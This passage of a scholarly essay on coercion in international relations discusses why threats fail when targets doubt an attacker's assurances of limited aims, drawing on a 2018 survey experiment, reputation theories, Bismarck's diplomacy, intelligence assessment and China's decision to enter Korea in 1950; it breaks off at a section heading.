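*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) also blames the coercer's strength, but focuses on what happens after the present dispute is settled. A strong state cannot commit to making no more demands, so its target fights to show that it will not be an easy victim next time. Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border near Leningrad, and at one point his negotiators went over a map asking whether Finland might give up one island or another. Finland refused and lost more land in the war that followed than Stalin had demanded, but the Soviet Union may have lost 127,000 soldiers, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*.

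A challenger could offset the harm to the target's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful states tend to underestimate this harm and offer too little. In his later bargaining model, power also undermines coercion more directly, by encouraging coercers to make larger and riskier demands. Treisman (2004) gives reason for caution about the reputation argument, because he thinks the usual presumption against appeasement is far too strong. A weak state that exhausts itself resisting one neighbor may be less able to deter the next, whatever reputation it has earned.

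Max Abrahms, a political scientist who studies terrorism, argues that people who see an attacker use extreme violence conclude that its aims are extreme too, even if its stated demands are modest. Pauly cites his work among studies that blame the failure of terrorist violence on assurances nobody believes. This would be a particular problem for an attacker with limited aims, because more destruction would make its threat more painful but its promise to stop less believable.

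These explanations overlap but differ on what would help. Sechser expects a generous side payment to help, while Pauly doubts that it would reassure a target that expects to be punished anyway. If the coercer were about to leave the region for good, Sechser's target would have less reason to protect its reputation and should be readier to give way, but Pauly's would still refuse if it expected to be bombed before the coercer left. For Abrahms, the choice of weapons and victims matters even when power and demands are the same. An attacker that destroyed an isolated laboratory should more easily convince the target that its aims were limited than one that pursued the same aim by bombing a city. Neither the fear of future demands nor Pauly's three reasons would by themselves predict that difference.

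### Whether American threats are simply too cheap

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) nearly reverses Pauly's diagnosis. She argues that drones, contractors, a volunteer army and wars paid for with borrowed money let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that threatening it is weak evidence of American resolve. In her data, American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward.

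Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* points out that these percentages rest on 19 cases, too few to rule out chance. It also questions three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a nuclear threat against China in 1953 reached Beijing. The naval deployment of 1970 was meant to deter the Soviet Union, not to make Syria leave Jordan. The bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972 produced nearly the same agreement that Hanoi had accepted three months earlier. Without those three cases, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent and the decline disappears.

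Sechser also finds the logic odd, because if force really were cheap, nobody should doubt that the United States would use it. In his view, long ground wars are still expensive for Americans, and their enemies know it. Before and during the Libyan war of 2011, Gaddafi believed that the United States would not occupy his country, and President Obama confirmed this by publicly ruling out ground troops. This was in effect an assurance that the war would be limited, and because Gaddafi had good reason to believe it, he had less reason to give in. The same trade-off therefore also works in reverse, with a credible limit weakening the threat.

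Doubts about American resolve may also have mattered in Iraq. Shortly before Saddam ended cooperation with inspectors in 1998, he told his advisers that bombing was likely but a full-scale war was not. In November 2002, when the threat was much greater, he let inspectors return although he had no better reason to expect relief. Pauly says his theory fails this test, though he adds that Saddam had already disarmed and had little left to concede.

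### Iran's partial retreat in 2003

Iran is a harder case for the theory, because it had a real weapons program to give up. An organization called the AMAD Plan had been working toward five nuclear warheads since about 2000. In the autumn of 2003, with American troops in both Iraq and Afghanistan, Iran closed the organization and dropped its plan to build and test a device by the end of that year. It also suspended uranium enrichment and agreed to more intrusive inspections. A senior Bush administration official, asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, had replied, "Take a number," and the administration had made no effort to assure Iran that concessions would spare it.

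The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. If punishment means a loss of 200 instead of 100, and its probability is still 90 percent after defiance and 50 percent after compliance, defiance has an expected loss of 180 and compliance one of 145. The target concedes because compliance still makes punishment less likely. Pauly's chapter on Iran calls the episode largely inconsistent with his theory, but *When Do Threats Work?* treats it as evidence that assurance is necessary and that its credibility can vary with the severity of the threat. The second reading makes the theory hard to refute without separate evidence of what the target expected. The Iraqi tapes provide that evidence, but nothing comparable is available for Iran's leaders.

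Iran had at least one conditional promise in 2003, though not from the United States. Britain, France and Germany were holding off on referring Iran's case to the Security Council, and Iran negotiated with them to prevent a referral. This may have given Iran some reason to think it would benefit from complying, even if it could not rule out an American attack.

Iran also retreated only partly. It split its nuclear research into open and hidden parts and continued some weapons work in forms that were easier to deny. A letter reportedly conveyed to Washington offered to negotiate over the program. Its first request was that the United States not support changing Iran's political system from outside. Washington did not answer. If Iran's leaders feared they might be attacked even after conceding, they had good reason to keep part of the program in reserve.

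## Whether a record of restraint makes the next promise believable

A powerful state is unlikely to give up much of its strength just to reassure the countries it threatens, but it may be able to point to its record. Schelling allowed that a long history of keeping its word could help a state persuade a target that no second demand would follow the first. Cebul and colleagues built on this exception with a theory in which a state earns a reputation for restraint by keeping the bargains it wins through coercion and making no further demands on targets that comply. They argue that the strongest states need this reputation most, because their targets have the most reason to fear another demand.

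A reputation for restraint is different from a reputation for honesty. If a government has threatened war and backed down but has kept every agreement it signed, a target can doubt its threats and still trust its promises. For the same reason, a state should be able to build a record of restraint without making its threats less believable, whereas sending troops home can weaken the threat as well as strengthen the promise.

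### Collateral and evidence

A record of restraint can make a new promise believable by giving the state something to lose. If targets give way more readily to a state known for stopping when it said it would, a state that breaks its word loses that advantage, and the next target will resist. Cebul and colleagues add that a state with a good record may also find it easier to keep allies and trading partners and to avoid sanctions. Even an ambitious government might therefore keep a promise it would prefer to break.

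A state's record can also be evidence of what it wants. A government that could have demanded more from a beaten opponent, but did not, is less likely to have unlimited aims than one that always came back with new demands. Restraint is better evidence when the state was strong, because a weak state may have had no choice.

In a commitment problem, the target doubts that the attacker will have enough incentive to keep its promise, even if it is sure of the attacker's motives. A record of restraint then helps only as collateral, a good name that the attacker would lose by breaking its word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker could gain 30 by resuming its campaign after the target complies. Its good name is worth 5 a year to it, starting next year, and it values each year's benefits at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The good name is then worth 45 in total, so the attacker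 keeps its word. If complying weakens the target so much that the attacker could gain 80 by resuming, the same attacker breaks its word. More evidence about its motives would not help the target, because the motives have not changed. The promise would be believable only if the good name were worth more than 80.

### The experiment

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played an adviser to a fictional US president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's fictional leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over, but threatened "more active measures" if the United States refused. Respondents read that this meant harassing American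 patrols to push the US military out of waters near China.

The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that American forces were superior in the region, and others that Chinese forces were. All read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another disputed group, the Paracel Islands. In one version China had kept to the deal, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

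Respondents then chose a response to the demand on a four-step scale, from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They also rated, on five-step scales, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if Washington refused the demand, and how likely if Washington gave in. The first rating measured the credibility of the threat, and the second measured the credibility of the assurance. The table shows how many steps each fact moved the average answer.

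| | Credibility of the assurance | Credibility of the threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | no detectable effect | −0.29 |
| China had military superiority | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |

As the theory predicted, a record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. In a simulation that held respondents' other characteristics at their averages, such a record made them about 13 percent less willing to resist. The effect on trust was modest. If the scale runs from 0 to 4, with 2 meaning that China was as likely as not to keep pushing, the average rose from 1.72 to 2.06, so respondents went from leaning slightly against the assurance to being evenly divided about it. The version of China's record they had read explained only about 2 percent of the variation in their answers.

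The results for military power support only part of the argument that strength undermines assurances. Chinese superiority made the promise less believable, but it made the threat so much more believable that respondents became readier to give in. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China no more than "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. They suggest that when a target is already sure the attacker will strike, more power might do little except make the promise less believable. The experiment did not test such a case.

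The effect of power on assurances is also the least secure of the main results. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2020) apply a strict correction for running several tests in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*. After the correction, the effect of power is not statistically significant at the usual level in the simplest model, but it is once the model includes controls such as age and party. The effects of restraint remain significant in every model.

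### How far the experiment reaches

The respondents were members of the public, who do not decide whether to give in to China. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to respond in the same direction, and perhaps more strongly, because experienced officials are better at thinking several moves ahead. They repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree. With controls included, the effect of restraint on trust was about 25% larger in this group than in the whole sample, and its effect on willingness to resist was about 50% larger. But age and education are weak proxies for experience of running a government in a crisis.

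Another problem is that respondents did not have to work out for themselves what China's conduct implied, because the survey described Vietnam's reaction to it. Those who read that China had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate also read that Vietnam was expressing "skepticism that China will ever be satisfied with a compromise accord." In the other version, Vietnam thanked China for its commitment. A real government looking at an attacker's history would have to draw its own conclusions, often from conflicting accounts.

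The experiment also had no group that read nothing about China's record, so the 0.34 gap between a good record and a bad one could mean that restraint earns trust, that pressing for more destroys it, or some of each. An attacker with no relevant history would need to know which to judge whether its promise would be believed.

Cebul and colleagues regard the use of one past episode as a hard test, since a longer record should have a larger effect. But other features of the scenario made it easier for past restraint to have an effect. The earlier deal was also about islands, and respondents were deciding whether to give up islands that were not American. A government under attack must decide while its people are dying, and it may be risking its own survival. An adviser who would accept a somewhat doubtful promise over the Senkakus might reasonably refuse a similar one in that position.

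### Whether adversaries give credit for restraint

Some scholars doubt that states earn reputations of this kind. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer argued that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Drawing on the psychology of how people explain behavior, he argued that observers attribute an adversary's unwelcome actions to its character and expect more of the same, but attribute its welcome actions to circumstances. Mercer was writing about resolve, but his argument also applies well to restraint. A target that sees an attacker stop may conclude that the attacker had run short of bombs or feared a third country, and neither explanation would give the target much reason to expect restraint next time.

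The attacker is likely to see its own conduct differently than its target does. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, summarizes Mercer's point that people attribute their own good behavior to good character. If he is right, an attacker that has stopped before will expect more credit for stopping than its target will give, and may be surprised when the target prepares for the worst.

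Daryl Press objects that governments in a crisis pay little attention to the past. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether those countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favored the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany. A target that reasoned the same way about assurances would take little comfort from an attacker's spotless record if the attacker had a great deal to gain by continuing and nothing could stop it.

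Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply most directly to both men in *Revisiting Reputation*. They argue that Press separates past behavior too sharply from present interests, because governments use the past to estimate what an opponent cares about. By the time a crisis begins, governments have already drawn their conclusions and no longer need to mention them. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its leaders took Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as a sign that it would not fight for a colony. A historian who looked only at records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

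Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also examined militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years, even after they controlled for how often countries got into disputes. The effect was smaller, at about 60 percent, among challengers other than the one to which the country had yielded. This is hard to reconcile with Mercer's theory, under which observers should attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances because they welcome it.

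However, the finding concerns resolve and may not apply to restraint. A government that wrongly concludes that a rival is timid may have to withdraw a demand or fight a war it did not expect, but it may not survive wrongly concluding that an attacker is restrained. Governments would therefore be sensible to ask for much more evidence of restraint than of timidity.

### Past aggression and resistance

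There is less cross-national evidence on restraint itself. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used data on more than 200 coercive threats to study when targets resist. According to Cebul and colleagues' summary of the results, targets were more likely to resist when the coercer was close by, could project power over distance or had a history of aggression toward them. Coercers that were less able to return with new challenges succeeded more often.

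Sechser attributes the pattern to targets protecting their own reputations, as in his account of Finland. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a target sees no point in conceding if the coercer will make more demands anyway. The data don't show which explanation is right, and Sechser acknowledges that he has no direct proof that disbelief in assurances drives the pattern. But the direction of the result is some indirect evidence that it does. A history of aggression and an ability to project power should make a threat more believable and so encourage targets to give in, yet these targets were more likely to resist.

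His finding shows that a bad record reduces a state's credibility, but not that a good one increases it. Even Mercer would expect targets to remember aggression, because people attribute unwelcome conduct to character. The survey experiment also lacked a neutral group, so the evidence that pressing for more reduces trust in a state is stronger than the evidence that stopping increases it.

### Whose reputation it is, and how long it lasts

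A record of restraint may be less convincing to a target if the leader who built it has left office. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, who found that reputations attach more to leaders who dominate the relevant area of policy, but can also outlast an administration. Their examples are President Trump's personal reputation for volatility and the long-standing American reputation for refusing to negotiate with groups that take its citizens hostage. Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* emphasizes individual leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, however, found that a country that had backed down was about as likely to face a challenge whether or not the leader responsible was still in power.

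The answer matters especially when reputation serves as collateral for a promise. In the earlier example, a good name worth 5 a year was worth 45 to a state that expected to benefit from it indefinitely. It is worth less than 9 to a leader who has two years left in office and cares only about his own reputation, so he would break his word for a gain of 30. A successor can also decide that the old promise does not bind him, which may be what happened to Gaddafi in 2011.

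Scholars know less about how fast a reputation fades. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed in their measure that the effect of each dispute declines by a tenth every year and vanishes after ten years, though they also tried other rates. Cebul and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe a less regular process. In their account, a reputation weakens as old behavior becomes a poorer guide to the present and grows stronger when the state repeats that behavior, but it may also last almost unchanged until some shock makes everyone reconsider.

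### Bismarck's Germany after 1871

Cebul and colleagues use Otto von Bismarck as their historical example. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and, with its German allies, France in 1870–71. The new German Empire was then the strongest power on the continent, and its neighbors had good reason to fear that it would attack them next. Bismarck had taken no territory from Austria, and after 1871 he used treaties to persuade the other powers that Germany wanted no further changes to borders. According to Cebul and colleagues, this calmed their fears for a time and delayed an alliance between France and Russia "for several decades."

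Bismarck took no land from Austria after defeating it, and Austria became Germany's ally in 1879. France, which lost Alsace and part of Lorraine after its own defeat, remained hostile. This fits the idea that restraint earns trust, but Press could explain it without reputation, since Austria-Hungary wanted German help against Russia and France wanted its provinces back. The other powers did not trust Germany at once, either. In 1875, amid rumors that Germany was planning another war against France, Britain and Russia warned Berlin not to attack.

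Bismarck backed his record of restraint with a written commitment. Under the secret Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, Germany and Russia each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, but Russia's promise did not apply if Germany attacked France. Such an attack would have exceeded Germany's professed aims and lost it Russian neutrality when it needed that neutrality most. The risk of this loss gave Russia a firmer basis for trusting Germany's assurances than Bismarck's past behavior did.

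Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890, and the new government let the treaty lapse that June, although Russia wanted to renew it. France and Russia completed their alliance in January 1894, 23 years after the French defeat and less than four years after Bismarck's fall, so "several decades" is generous. Cebul and colleagues blame his successors, but Bismarck was partly responsible. In 1887 he had stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, which helped push Russia to borrow in Paris.

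Germany attacked none of its neighbors between 1890 and 1894, so its record of keeping the peace was longer when Russia allied with France than it had been under Bismarck. But that record did not reassure Russia enough to make up for the loss of Bismarck and the Reinsurance Treaty he had negotiated.

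## Reading intentions from military capabilities instead of declarations

A government that doubts both an attacker's words and its record can still watch the attacker's forces. Aircraft and ammunition are harder to fake than a press statement, and many soldiers and scholars think they are the best available guide to what an enemy will do.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about intentions into signals and indices. Governments send signals for others to read, and a deceptive government can often send the same signal as an honest one. An index is conduct or a characteristic that observers believe because it is hard to fake. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, describes indices as too costly or too integral to the actor to be faked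 "on the cheap." An assurance of limited aims is a signal, while the number of tanker aircraft near the target is an index, because an air force cannot keep up a long campaign at a distance without aerial refueling.

An index can inform the target even when the attacker would rather hide it. It stops being useful if the attacker knows others rely on it and finds an easy way to fake it. The decoy bombers that flew west over the Pacific in June 2025 could mislead only people who treated bomber movements as an index of where the raid would come from.

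What counts as an index also depends on the observer's theories. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of unrest in an adversary's cities. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract angry citizens will take riots as a warning, while a colleague who rejects that theory will ignore them.

### The rule of judging capabilities first

An old military precept is that intelligence should estimate what an adversary can do, not what it intends. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002), who spent three decades as an American analyst trying to warn of attacks, traces this precept to the needs of field commanders. She considers it sound for a commander whose enemy might attack at any moment. A government that applied it to an assurance of limited aims would disregard the assurance and prepare for whatever the forces within range could do.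 The case for doing so rests on several premises, all open to question.

Grabo disputed both parts of the claim that a government can measure capabilities but can only guess at intentions. American analysts greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and they usually underestimated the size of enemy build-ups. Intentions were sometimes easier to judge. During the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to keep supplying its units in the South through Laos, but they struggled to estimate how much arrived. Grabo also gave the example of the German high command in the spring of 1944, facing the Allied armies across the Channel. It would have been absurd for the Germans to conclude that they could not judge whether an invasion was coming. But the same armies could have landed at Calais or in Normandy, and Allied deception kept the Germans expecting the main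 landing at Calais.

Defenders of the rule also assume that preparing for too much is safer than preparing for too little. In November 1950, the UN command in Korea advanced without preparing for a major Chinese attack because it presumed that China did not intend one, though it could have dug trenches without provoking anyone. For a government that has just suffered a limited strike, however, preparing for the worst may mean firing its missiles before it loses them, which could bring on the larger war it fears. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether to disperse aircraft and shelter leaders than for deciding whether to retaliate.

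A third assumption is that a state's military forces reveal its purpose. The realist scholar John Mearsheimer argues that states must "assume the worst" about one another, since how aggressive a state can be depends mainly on its power. Grabo made a weaker claim, that states seldom undertake a large and sudden build-up without expecting to use it. But a state may expect to use its forces as a threat. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, because Moscow agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo replied that Washington had been ready to attack if it had to. That is true, but a build-up can be good evidence that a state is willing to fight without showing what it would accept instead. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) makes a similar point about American missile defenses and weapons able to destroy Chinese nuclear forces. These are more likely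 meant to make China think that Washington would tolerate more nuclear risk in a crisis, and they do not show that the United States intends to start a nuclear war.

Finally, the rule treats declarations as worthless. In 1934 Germany was still militarily weaker than Britain, and the British Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to risk a war with Britain while the balance was against it. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, paid attention to Hitler's writings and to German speeches and broadcasts, and by the middle of that year he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe soon. Hostile statements can be more informative than reassuring ones because they put relations at risk, as Bismarck's warning to Russia did in Trager's example. The target of a limited strike may therefore learn more from what the attacker's leaders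 tell their own supporters than from what they tell the target.

Grabo concluded that analysts should judge intentions in light of capabilities rather than choose between the two. *Study in Indications Methodology*, an earlier American study by Ramsey and Boerner, gives a practical reason for considering intentions. Detection devices can report an attack only once it is under way, leaving a few hours at most to respond, so earlier warning requires some estimate of what the enemy intends.

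### Whether rivals can know each other's intentions

Planning against capabilities would be much easier to defend if intentions were unknowable. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its present or future intentions. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, concludes that great powers therefore feel compelled to strengthen their forces and alliances, which can start arms races and even wars.

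In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato tests this view on relationships that other scholars consider trusting, including those between Germany and Russia under Bismarck and between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments kept mistrusting each other and competing for advantage. If he is right about Bismarck, the Reinsurance Treaty managed Russian suspicion but did not remove it.

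Four scholars contested the 2014 article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015). Their other work explains what they think observers can learn. Charles Glaser argues that a military build-up can convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security. By the same logic, a state that forgoes weapons useful for expansion gives some evidence that it does not want to expand. Andrew Kydd has also defended costly signals of this kind. Mark Haas emphasizes domestic institutions, and in his account most American leaders believed that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was a sincere liberal only after he proposed major democratic reforms.

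Yoder supports part of Rosato's case. Buying only defensive weapons reassures other states only if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is often impossible for the leading weapons of the day. When defensive weapons are also the more efficient choice, many hostile states would buy them too, so the purchase reveals little about intentions. These difficulties weaken the evidence but do not make it worthless.

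Whether imperfect evidence is enough depends on how confident a government needs to be. In the earlier worked example, the target was better off absorbing the strike if it thought the chance that the attacker's aims were limited was greater than two-thirds. Imperfect evidence could make it that confident. But suppose the target would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by trusting an attacker with unlimited aims, because neither the government nor the country would survive. It would then need to be about 97 percent sure that the aims were limited. Rosato's doubts matter much more to a government in that position, even if Glaser is right that states can learn something about each other.

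### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The dispute is about what governments could reasonably infer. Yarhi-Milo studied how they actually judge an adversary's intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports as well as interviews with former officials. She examined American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. In each case she asked which evidence officials cited and when their opinions changed. She expanded the work into a book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014).

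Intelligence services mostly judged intentions by military capabilities. In the late 1970s, American agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their estimates on Soviet military strength, and those that thought the Soviet Union weaker also thought its aims more moderate. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to expertise, since agencies spend years tracking missiles and divisions and know less about intentions. Analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then inferring intentions from those estimates.

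Leaders relied more on an adversary's conduct, their own theories and vivid impressions, especially those formed in meetings. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain considered him "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Chamberlain believed that Hitler wanted only the Sudetenland, but some of his ministers, who gave more weight to Hitler's broken promises, were skeptical. After four summits with Gorbachev, Reagan described their relationship as close to a friendship.

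Leaders in the same government could also disagree about whether a use of force was limited. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter concluded that Moscow was expansionist and might go on into neighboring countries. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive and that Moscow had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan.

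By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had decided that Soviet aims had changed. American intelligence agencies did not reach that conclusion in their coordinated estimates until mid-1989, and an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of peaceful aims, not even the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

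Yarhi-Milo did not try to determine who was right, and her cases do not show that either method is reliable. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong, but the Chiefs of Staff also doubted in 1938 that Germany wanted all of Czechoslovakia, and in April of that year they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before 1942. Her findings also concern how two democracies judged long-term intentions. A dictatorship under bombardment might weigh evidence differently, and it would have far less time.

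Two parts of one government could easily read the same assurance in opposite ways. An attacker's president might telephone the target's leader and persuade him that the bombing is over, while the target's intelligence service reports that more refueling tankers have arrived. The call may be enough if the leader alone decides whether to retaliate, but the tankers may matter more if he has already given missile commanders permission to fire when they think a larger attack is coming. An attacker that wants its assurance to work has to find out who will act on it, and may need to reassure both the leader and the commanders.

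### Reading a strike in progress

Forces gathered for a small operation are usually enough to begin a larger one. To bomb a single buried plant, an attacker may need escorts for its bombers, aircraft to destroy radars along the route, tankers, rescue teams, and missile defenses at any base the target country might hit in return. It would need nearly all of the same forces on the first night of a war meant to overthrow the government. The more carefully an attacker with limited aims protects itself against retaliation, the more its preparations resemble those for a long war. The absence of an invasion force is good evidence that the attacker does not plan to occupy the country, but much weaker evidence that it will stop bombing.

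The choice of targets can be as misleading as the size of the force. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, examines how an American campaign intended only to win a conventional war with China could look like an attempt to destroy China's nuclear weapons. The United States might attack missiles, submarines, air defenses, and command and control systems, and China also depends on systems of these kinds to keep its nuclear forces safe and usable. As these systems were destroyed, Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that Washington was trying to disarm them with conventional weapons or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Wartime pressures might make them more pessimistic. They might then decide that their least bad option was limited nuclear use, hoping to gain a military advantage or force the United States to stop.

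James Acton (2018) identifies a related danger in systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its satellites. Russia could mistake this for the prelude to an attack on its nuclear forces. Acton thinks cyber operations could be especially risky, since the victim may not know whether an intruder wants to win the conventional war or disable the nuclear deterrent.

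In 2015, Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the region, put the likelihood of a US-Chinese nuclear crisis at "somewhere between nil and zero". Talmadge quotes him in her essay *Beijing's Nuclear Option* and calls his confidence misguided. A rebuttal published by Arcanum applies the same phrase to her scenario and argues that a war would be a maritime campaign, not an immediate full-scale assault on military targets in mainland China. A maritime campaign would give China less reason to fear for its nuclear forces. But this disagreement is about what the United States would attack, and it does not settle how China would interpret the broader campaign if Washington chose one.

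To tell a campaign against their nuclear forces from one meant to win a conventional war, Chinese leaders would need to look for things that only the first requires.

| Evidence | Points to a conventional campaign | Points to an attack on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines attacked | Attack submarines near the fighting | Submarines carrying nuclear missiles, even far from the fighting |
| Missiles attacked | Conventional launchers within range of the battle | Silos and launchers used only for nuclear missiles |
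| Radars and command posts attacked | Those directing the local battle | Those that warn of nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear units |
| Timing | Attacks slow once the local battle is won | Attacks on nuclear forces continue regardless |

None of these would be conclusive. An American commander hunting attack submarines might sink one carrying nuclear missiles by mistake, and the evidence from timing might come too late for China to save its deterrent. Jervis proposed that people rely more on their existing theories to interpret evidence when it is more ambiguous, so Chinese leaders who already expected a disarming attack would probably interpret a few accidental losses as evidence of one.

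The attack could also destroy the systems China needs to make these distinctions. Without its early-warning radars and communications, China might not know which submarines had survived or whether more missiles were coming. An attacker that wants the target to see that its aims are limited therefore has a reason to spare those systems, even if that makes the conventional war harder to win.

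## Korea, 1950: why China discounted American assurances

In the autumn of 1950, China's leaders had to judge whether the American-led UN army moving north through Korea would stop at their border. On 16 November President Truman assured them that the United States had never intended "to carry hostilities into China." Chinese troops had by then been in Korea for four weeks, and by the end of the month they had forced the UN army to retreat. Historians disagree about whether an earlier or better assurance could have kept China out of the war.

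### Two limits that Washington abandoned

China had already seen Truman go back on one promise. In January 1950, after Mao Zedong's Communists had won the mainland and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had fled to Taiwan, Truman announced that he did not intend to use American forces to interfere there and promised to stay out of the Chinese civil war (statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute). North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and two days later Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to block a Communist attack on the island. The January pledge may have been sincere, since the invasion changed how Washington saw the region, but Beijing now called it a lie (Donggil Kim, 2016, *New insights into Mao's initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention*).

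The stated aim of the war in Korea also changed, in little more than three months, from restoring a border to removing it. On 25 June, the UN Security Council asked only that North Korea withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. UN troops landed at Incheon, far behind the North Korean front, on 15 September and retook Seoul on 28 September. Truman then authorized an advance into the North. On 7 October, the UN General Assembly recommended steps toward a unified Korea, and American troops began crossing the parallel, though Kim dates their advance to the following day. Achieving the new aim would put an army on the Yalu River, at China's border.

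### Zhou's warning through Panikkar

The United States did not recognize the Communist government, so the two sides relied on go-betweens, chiefly K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. On 25 September, according to a history published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, Panikkar thought that China would stay out. A few days later, the American ambassador in Moscow reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950) that Panikkar now said Chinese leaders believed an American army entering North Korea would go on into Manchuria and China to restore Chiang. This report had passed from Panikkar to the Indian government, then to the British, and then to a British diplomat in Moscow before it reached the Americans.

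Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, first warned the United States publicly, in a speech for the first anniversary of the People's Republic. He said that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbor, as China Mail's *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950) reported on 2 October. At one in the morning on 3 October, he summoned Panikkar. According to the Chinese text of their talk, in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that China would have to *guan* if American troops crossed the parallel. The verb can mean to concern oneself with a matter or to take charge of it. The version that reached Washington was more definite. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) told American embassies that China would send troops if US forces crossed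 but not if only South Koreans did. Kim has not found the exception for South Koreans in any Chinese document.

Zhou also explained why he would not rely on American restraint. Three Western foreign ministers had an understanding that their forces would not cross without UN approval, but he thought it might not bind Washington. Panikkar shared his doubts and said General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, was pressing the American government hard. Panikkar also worried that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while India would need about eighteen to receive his telegram and act on it. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

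Secretary of State Dean Acheson told British officials on 4 October that they should not be too frightened of what was "probably a Chinese Communist bluff." He thought hesitating was riskier, and that it was too late to stop the advance anyway. Other officials suspected that Beijing was using Panikkar to plant the threat. But *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) finds that even officials who doubted that China would intervene grew more worried as the warnings came in, and that a small minority in the State Department was seriously concerned about entering the North.

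Acheson was closer to the truth than his later reputation suggests, because China's leaders had not yet agreed to fight when Zhou threatened war. Hours before Zhou saw Panikkar, Mao had told Stalin that China would not send troops for now. Later on 3 October, Mao told a North Korean envoy that China would help in any way except by sending troops. Some historians think China gave the warning to buy time for preparations, while Kim thinks Zhou hoped to stop the Americans at the parallel so that China would not have to fight.

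### How China decided to enter

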